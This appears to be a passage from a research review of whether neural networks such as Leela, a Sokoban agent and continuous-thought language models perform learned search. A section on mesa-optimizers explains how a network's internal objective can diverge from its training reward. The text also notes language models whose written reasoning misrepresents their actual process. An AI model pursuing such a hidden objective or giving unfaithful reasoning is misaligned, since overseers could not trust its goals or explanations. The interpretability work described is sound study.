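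Hao and colleagues also looked for search more directly. They made the model return to words after one or two vectors and measured the probability of each category it might name next. In their example, the highest probability after one vector was 0.33, for "lempus". After two vectors it was 0.87, for "rorpus", which follows from one of the other first options rather than from "lempus". They interpret the probabilities as values and the pattern as breadth-first search.

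Spread-out probabilities aren't evidence that the model compared candidates, though, just as they aren't in a policy head's output. They may reflect uncertainty after one vector, and the model may then have solved the problem in another way. To show that "lempus" was a candidate, the researchers would have to weaken its representation in the first vector and find that its successors lose probability after the second.

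### Several graph nodes in one vector

A vector can hold several options at once in a precise sense. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a two-layer transformer with continuous thoughts can work out which nodes of a graph are reachable from a given start. Each node v has its own direction u_v, of length 1 and at right angles to the others. After c steps, the vector is

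t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × Σ u_v

where the sum runs over V_c, the set of nodes reachable within c steps, and |V_c| is the number of nodes in the set.

In a graph with links R→A, R→B and B→C, the first vector is u_R. After one step it is (u_R + u_A + u_B)/√3. Its inner product with each of those three directions is 1/√3, or about 0.58, and with u_C it is 0. After another step, the vector also includes u_C, and its inner product with each of the four directions is 0.5.

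In each step, the first layer stores the two ends of each link at that link's token. The second layer attends to links that start at a node in the current vector and adds the nodes where those links end to the vector. An MLP then removes weak signals and makes the remaining weights equal. At the end, the network checks which of two possible destinations has the stronger signal.

This process is breadth-first search, and it needs only as many steps as the longest of the shortest paths in the graph. The best method known that uses written tokens needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes, though nobody has proved that so many are necessary. But the construction has no value estimates that favour one branch over another. It keeps every reachable node, and its only comparison is between two destinations at the end. A single vector also doesn't store which link led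 to each node.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer network from scratch on a version of ProsQA, where guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The network was almost perfectly accurate. Networks that wrote out their steps reached about 75 per cent with two layers and 83 per cent with 12.

The trained network resembles the construction most closely at the first step. At that step, attention summed over the network's heads averaged 2.12 for links from reachable nodes and 0.04 for other links. By the fourth step, these averages were 0.29 and 0.12, while links on the correct route received 2.23. The network seems to start with several branches and then concentrate on one. This may be because its training solutions contained only the correct route. However, a second network whose training targets were random nodes at the right distance also favoured the correct route, so the training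 targets can't be the whole explanation.

The evidence from the trained network consists of attention scores and inner products. It is roughly as strong as evidence from a good probe, and it fits a detailed account of what the weights could do. The missing experiment, in the small graph, is to subtract u_B from the vector after one step. C should then not appear after the next step, and A should be unaffected.

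*Emergence of Superposition (2025)* explains mathematically how training could produce these vectors. In a simplified two-layer transformer, the strength of the match between the network's current nodes and outgoing links stays bounded during training. The network therefore continues to explore several links instead of committing to the first promising one.

### Later tests of continuous thoughts

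*The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) reports that removing the vectors from language models fine-tuned by the Coconut method changed their predictions by at most 1.0 per cent. Probing the vectors for the entities in each problem revealed no step-by-step reasoning. These models evidently reach their answers in some other way.

This doesn't contradict the findings of Zhu and colleagues. A pretrained language model has many layers and may be able to solve a problem without its continuous thoughts, whereas a two-layer network trained from scratch has much less capacity to do so. But a result from the small network may not hold for larger ones.

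*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) tested whether Coconut relies on shortcuts by planting clues, some of them misleading, in questions that require combining several facts. A model trained with clues that pointed to the right answer scored close to 100 per cent when tested with such clues, 13 per cent without clues, and almost 0 when the clues pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without clues scored slightly above 60 per cent in all three tests.

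Almost any network might learn to use such a reliable clue, so the scores alone are weak evidence against continuous thoughts. The paper also reports that errors caused by the clues increased sharply once training began to replace written steps with vectors. But the later training stages also gave the model more practice with the clues, so the timing doesn't prove that the vectors caused the increase.

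Other methods guide the vectors more closely. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which reproduces Coconut on three language models, also examines CODI, which trains a model to match the activations of a teacher that writes out its steps. This pushes the model more directly to keep those steps. However, *MUX* (2026) cites research in which methods that reduced shortcuts also made the vectors less able to hold several hypotheses. If that is right, making the vectors follow written steps faithfully may also remove the alternatives that a search would need.

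### Leela's training on visit counts

Leela was trained on the results of Monte Carlo tree search, which explored possible continuations from each training position and returned more often to moves that looked promising. If the search visited move A 700 times, move B 200 times and move C 100 times, the policy head's targets for those moves were 70, 20 and 10 per cent. The training data don't include the lines the search examined after each move, or the reason it visited A most often.

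Lehnert and colleagues make the same distinction between their method and AlphaZero, which also trains on the output of a tree search and treats the search itself as a black box. As the network improves, it guides the search better, and the search then provides better training targets. After many rounds, the network can give answers in a single forward pass that earlier versions could reach only with a search.

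The visit counts contain more information than the best move alone, because they show how the search divided its effort. Leela was trained to match these counts, so it spreads its probability over several moves. When the search visited several moves often, a network that put all its probability on the best one would match the target badly. The spread therefore doesn't show that Leela compared the moves.

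Leela can't have copied the tree search step by step, since it has only 15 layers and the search may visit hundreds of positions one after another. It could match the search's visit counts with better rules of thumb, a narrow search of its own, or a mixture of the two. Leela looks ahead along single lines of play, so it doesn't rely only on rules about the current position. Training on the counts can't have taught it this method directly, so look-ahead must have developed because it helped Leela predict them. Leela still doesn't match the search in every position. In the puzzles where its last layers discard the right move, the training search almost always prefers that move.

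### Telling surviving search from learned answers

Accuracy, success on new problems and a close match with visit counts are all behavioural evidence, so they can't show that a network has learned a search program's method. To show that, researchers need to find parts of the search inside the network that don't appear in its answer, especially the options the search rejected.

Dualformer is well suited to this. Suppose a maze has two routes to the goal, one of 12 steps and one of 15, and the network answers without a trace. These findings would support different conclusions:

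| Finding before the network writes its route | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Its answer is optimal | The network can give the right answer |
| A probe finds the walls and open squares | The network has a map |
| A probe finds distances from the start along both routes, which it can't find in the solution-only network | Training on traces taught the network to compute distances, including on the route it rejects |
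| Raising the represented length of the shorter route from 12 to 20 makes it choose the other | It compares the routes by their represented lengths |

The probe should look for c, the number of steps from the start, because h can be calculated from the coordinates alone. The intervention should leave the represented walls unchanged. Otherwise the network might choose the other route just because the first now looks blocked.

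Written traces need a similar test, since a network might write a plausible search but choose its answer some other way. Hao and colleagues mention earlier research in which language models' written reasoning did not match the process they used. In a trace for the same maze, a researcher could raise the written costs along the shorter route and let the network continue. A network that is searching in its tokens should examine the longer route next and include it in the plan. If it still writes the 12-step route, the plan did not depend on the written costs.

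## Whether the observed structures add up to search

Of all the networks examined so far, the Sokoban network DRC(3,3) makes the best case for learned search. The strongest argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A system searches if it considers several plans, evaluates them and picks one by the evaluation.
2. DRC(3,3) considers several plans, because it can represent two routes for the same box.
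3. It evaluates them, because the activation along a route falls when the route runs into a wall.
4. It picks by the evaluation, because the direction with the stronger activation suppresses the others.
5. Therefore DRC(3,3) searches.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject either the definition of search or one of the claims about the network. Whether the network searches depends largely on what counts as a plan and what counts as evaluating one.

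### The mesa-optimizer claim

Taufeeque and colleagues go further in *Interpreting learned search* and call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training optimizes a network's weights to score well on a training objective. If the trained network also optimizes, by searching for options that score well on an objective of its own, it is a mesa-optimizer. The two objectives can differ. For example, training might reward an agent for solving levels quickly, while the agent internally searches for any plan that gets the boxes onto the targets.

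Taufeeque and colleagues say their Sokoban network shows that "agentic" mesa-optimizers exist. Von Oswald and colleagues had earlier argued that transformers can fit a linear regression to examples in their prompt and so minimize the regression's error, but Taufeeque and colleagues consider that "hardly agentic behavior". The Sokoban network, by contrast, chooses actions that change its surroundings.

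Whether DRC(3,3) counts as a mesa-optimizer also depends on the definition. Hubinger and colleagues require an objective function that is "explicitly represented within the system", as NicholasKees and janus quote them. In their conference slides, Taufeeque and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer as an AI that optimizes a goal and is itself the product of an optimizer. Their definition drops the requirement of explicit representation, which is the hardest one for DRC(3,3) to meet.

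### Whether it considers whole plans

A complete plan for a Sokoban level specifies a route for every box, the order of the pushes and the agent's walks between them. Nobody has shown that DRC(3,3) represents two complete plans, or that it evaluates even one as a whole. It extends and prunes routes locally, and directions compete one square at a time.

Working with unfinished plans doesn't disqualify it. The A* algorithm also rates the beginnings of routes, and abandons most of them before they reach the goal. The bigger problem is that the network considers each box separately, because the best route for each box may not belong to the best plan. Suppose two boxes each have a short route worth 5 and a long route worth 4, but taking both short routes makes the level unsolvable:

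| Box 1 | Box 2 | Sum of the separate ratings | Value of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 10 | 0 |
| Short | Long | 9 | 9 |
| Long | Short | 9 | 9 |
| Long | Long | 8 | 8 |

If the short routes for two boxes conflict, a system that rates each route separately takes both and fails, while a system that rates whole plans sends one box the long way round.

The agent that Bush and colleagues studied avoids some conflicts of this kind, but it may repair clashes as they appear, without comparing the four combinations. Levels like this one could help distinguish repair from comparison, especially if the two routes never share a square and the clash occurs because the agent loses access to a box.

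The network therefore considers several plans if a route for one box counts as a plan, but this is unproven if only a complete solution to the level counts. The first reading is reasonable and matches Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 definition, which allows partial plans. But it supports only the weaker conclusion that the network searches over routes for a box, and the network may not search over solutions to the level.

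### Whether it evaluates them

The network can choose a longer route over a shorter one, although the training reward penalises every step. Taufeeque and colleagues call this mismatch benign.

A network can be searching even if the objective it uses to evaluate options doesn't match the reward it was trained on. A chess program that rated positions only by counting pawns would play terribly, but it would still be searching. The term "mesa-optimizer" exists mainly because such a mismatch is possible.

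The strength of a route's activation depends partly on where the network represents the route as leading. In the wall experiment, researchers reversed the negative activation at a wall, and the network kept a route that it would otherwise have abandoned, although the board hadn't changed. This largely answers the objection that activation strength measures only which route the network is about to choose, which would make "it picks the route with the strongest activation" close to a tautology.

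There is much less evidence that the strengths rank workable routes against each other. The network may mainly evaluate whether a route is feasible, which is crude but still a form of evaluation. Someone trying keys in a lock learns only whether each key works, and most people would call that a search.

The value head is closer to the training reward, because it probably counts the active squares in the path channels and so depends on the plan's length. But the network doesn't feed this output back into the competition between routes, so it seems to choose routes by a different method from the one it uses to estimate future reward.

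### Whether the evaluation decides

The network breaks ties between routes with fixed biases, such as one that favours "down" over "right". These biases alone are not evidence against search, because ordinary search programs also have fixed rules for ties, and many take whichever option they generated first.

The bias matters if it also overrules real differences. In the earlier simplified model of the competition, each channel's new value was 1.5 times its old value minus half the other channel's. Raising the 1.5 to 1.6 for the "down" channel gives it a small advantage. If "right" starts ahead by 0.52 to 0.48, "down" overtakes it in the third round and wins. If "right" starts ahead by 0.55 to 0.45, it stays ahead. A bias this small decides close contests, and the evaluation still decides the rest.

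Nobody has measured how often the bias overrides a real difference in the trained network. A researcher could equalise the weights by which each direction reinforces itself and count how many choices change on ordinary levels. The claim that the evaluation determines the choice would be safe if only a few percent changed, but hard to defend if half did.

### The unexplained part of the network

Taufeeque and colleagues call the 21 unlabelled channels heuristics and are confident that they affect the action only through the short-term path channels. But the unlabelled channels are sometimes important, and the network appears to use them more on difficult levels.

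The researchers also can't explain why routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction. This tendency appears only when the box and the target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. They list four things that a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a transition model, a value function and a heuristic that determines which states to explore next. The unexplained tendency looks like part of such a heuristic.

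Their account also simplifies the parts it covers. It mostly leaves out the cell state, a second memory in each layer. Replacing the cell state with its average at the first tick of every step lowered the network's performance by 21 per cent. They reasonably treat this drop as minor, because doing the same to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any levels, but it is not negligible.

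It is safer to conclude that DRC(3,3) contains a search than that it solves levels by searching. The evidence that the network builds competing routes and eliminates one still holds despite the unlabelled channels, but those channels limit what that evidence explains. The decisions that most resemble search over whole solutions, such as which box to move first, are among those that the researchers don't understand.

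### Whether it has an explicit objective

If DRC(3,3) searches, it is a mesa-optimizer by the definition in the slides. Hubinger's definition also requires it to score its options with an objective it explicitly represents.

The channels that mark the target squares, where boxes should go, are the most obvious candidate for the network's objective, but they don't score anything by themselves. Activation from the targets feeds the routes, while the rule that a good route reaches a target and avoids walls comes from many filters and kernels. The same kernels also build the routes, and other parts of the network can raise or lower a route's activation, so it is hard to separate the objective from the rest of the network.

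NicholasKees and janus suggest checking whether the search can be retargeted. A general-purpose search has to accept its target as an input, so a researcher should be able to change the target without changing the rest of the search. DRC(3,3) passes a narrow version of this test, since it plans routes to the targets wherever they are on the board. Activating the target channels on an empty square, much as Mini and colleagues moved the represented cheese in their maze network, would show whether the internal target can be changed on its own. This intervention wouldn't make the network pursue another kind of goal, such as keeping the boxes away from the targets.

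The researchers have described the network with varying confidence. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan but almost no evidence of search. In *Interpreting learned search*, they say that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that they have found the value function of one. Their slides also call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", but say only that it has "sort of a value function". The title of the version they published at the ICLR conference in 2026 includes "planning" but not "search" or "value function".

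Others use different criteria. The post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* counts even its maze network, which is much simpler than DRC(3,3), as technically a learned optimizer. NicholasKees and janus are most concerned about general-purpose search, which can handle new kinds of problems and simplify them as it goes. DRC(3,3) is far from general-purpose, since its kernels encode the movements of one game.

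*Searching for Searching for Search* raises the more practical doubt that finding a network's search may not reveal its goal if most learned searches have no consistent objective. This doubt bears on the purpose of the Sokoban research. Garriga-Alonso said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that he wanted to find the mechanism by which small models represent long-term wants and turn them into action, and then look for similar "want machinery" in larger models. In DRC(3,3), the researchers found the machinery for building and choosing routes, but the goal is spread throughout that machinery.

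On balance, the term "mesa-optimizer" is defensible under the looser definition and doubtful under the original one. The dispute is partly about wording, but the original definition requires an objective that a researcher could read or replace, which would be useful to find.

### A wave that finds the shortest path

Some processes give the same results as search, but people disagree about whether they are searching. Suppose someone lights a fire at the entrance to a maze whose corridors are filled with dry grass. If the fire spreads at a constant speed, it first reaches the exit by the shortest route. Few people would say that the fire searched the maze, but breadth-first search, a standard search algorithm, does much the same thing in a computer.

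The fire burns the actual corridors, while the program works on a representation of them. A definition of search that requires represented options therefore excludes the fire but can still include the program. It also excludes natural selection, which acts on real organisms. NicholasKees and janus list natural selection and stochastic gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks, among the processes that not everyone agrees to call search.

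The wave also raises the question of what counts as an evaluation. If one route is 7 squares long and another is 13, a wave that advances one square per round arrives by the shorter route in round 7. The program can stop there without representing the number 7 or comparing it with 13. If it instead wrote the round number on each square and compared the numbers afterwards, it would choose the same route, but it would have an explicit value for each option.

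| Process | Rival options it represents | What rates them | Search by the working definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search in a chess program | Lines of play | A score for each line | Yes |
| Fire in a maze | None | Time of arrival | No |
| Breadth-first wave without stored distances | Partial routes | Order of arrival | Only if order of arrival counts as a value estimate |
| Breadth-first wave with stored distances | Partial routes | Distance | Yes, if it compares the distances |
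| Dead-end filling | None | Nothing | No |
| DRC(3,3) | Routes for a box | Activation strength | Yes, for single routes |

DRC(3,3) resembles the wave without stored distances when it picks the shorter route because that route connects first. It does more than the wave when it abandons a dead end in favor of another direction. Its handling of obstacles is therefore stronger evidence of search than its preference for short routes.

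*Searching for Searching for Search* defines search broadly enough to include binary search, which starts with every option and discards half at each step, and stochastic gradient descent, which keeps modifying a single option. Dead-end filling resembles binary search, and repairing a single plan resembles stochastic gradient descent, so a definition that includes both methods would probably include most of the networks in the maze and Sokoban research.

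Definitions based only on behaviour are wider still. NicholasKees and janus discuss Alex Flint's, under which an optimizing system reliably moves from many starting points towards a small set of end states. They observe that an image classifier narrows a huge range of images to a single label, which doesn't seem to be the kind of optimization that concerns people. Requiring a comparison between represented options avoids this problem, but it also excludes processes that may be just as capable. *Searching for Searching for Search* argues that if search is important to identify, then so is a process that imitates it.

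### The bag of heuristics

The main alternative to search is that networks combine many simple rules, with no overall algorithm. NicholasKees and janus mention the possibility that transformers are "just using a giant bag of heuristics". Two findings from other tasks show what this could look like.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) studied how several language models do simple arithmetic. They found a small set of important neurons that each respond to a pattern in the numbers, such as an operand within a certain range, and raise the scores of the answers that fit it. An unordered combination of these rules explained most of the models' accuracy. For 47 + 38, for example, one rule might favour every answer in the eighties and another every answer that ends in 5. Only 85 fits both rules, so it would score highest even though no part of the network has added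 the digits and carried the one.

The other finding comes from a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 forum post, reports that the network works out the state of the board using many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. The post does not rule out that the network also learned a single compact algorithm, but calls this less likely than the rules alone.

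These results show that training can produce a collection of rules even when a short exact procedure exists. They are weaker evidence about chess and Sokoban networks, because neither of the tasks studied in them requires choosing a good plan. The Othello network, for example, only has to identify which moves are legal.

Someone who holds the heuristics view could describe DRC(3,3) the same way. One of its kernels amounts to the rule "if a box will move right onto this square, it will probably leave to the right". Another lowers the activation next to a wall. The benefit of extra thinking time doesn't refute this description, since extra ticks might let the network compute more complex features of the board, as extra layers would.

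A heuristic can be a component of search, as it is in conventional chess engines. Whether a set of heuristic rules amounts to search depends on how the rules fit together. In the arithmetic models, the rules respond to the numbers in the question, and their outputs are added together, so the order doesn't matter. In DRC(3,3), the rules act on the network's representation of a plan, and each round starts from the routes that the previous round produced. A rule that depended only on the board would not have responded in the wall experiment, because the board stayed the same.

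This reply is partly persuasive, but reapplying a heuristic is not enough to count as search, since dead-end filling also applies one rule repeatedly to its own results. The Sokoban network is better described as searching because its rules extend alternative routes and then make them compete.

The difference between search and heuristics is also partly one of degree. NicholasKees and janus suggest counting bits of optimization, where finding one solution among 2^N candidates takes N bits, and identifying which steps contribute them. Suppose a box has 1,024 possible routes, which is 2^10. If the kernels build only two of them and the competition picks one, the rules for building routes contribute nine bits and the comparison contributes one. If the kernels build 64 routes, the comparison contributes six. Nobody has made this calculation for DRC(3,3), but it would be more informative than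 a yes or no answer. The evidence so far is two routes visible on one specially built level, which suggests that the comparison contributes fairly little.

### Leela and pattern matching

The same argument is much weaker for Leela, the chess network, because two of the premises lack direct support. Leela sometimes represents what would follow each of two first moves, but researchers haven't found a separate value for each move inside it, or a place where one move suppresses another before the output.

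Cruz admits that his methods cannot settle whether Leela plans or does sophisticated pattern matching, and attention head L12H12 shows why the two are hard to separate. The head responds to the same pattern of captures at different depths, which he takes as a sign of "general pattern-matching mechanisms across time". This is an elaborate heuristic if the patterns are in the current position, but if they are in moves the network has already represented, pattern matching is part of how it looks ahead, much as the kernels help the Sokoban network build routes.

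Cruz suggests that future research test Leela on positions absent from its training, or on versions of chess with slightly different rules. Success on new positions would help to rule out memorisation, but it could also come from good heuristics. Under changed rules, a network that searches could fail as badly as one that matches patterns, because it would still predict the consequences of its moves using the rules it learned.
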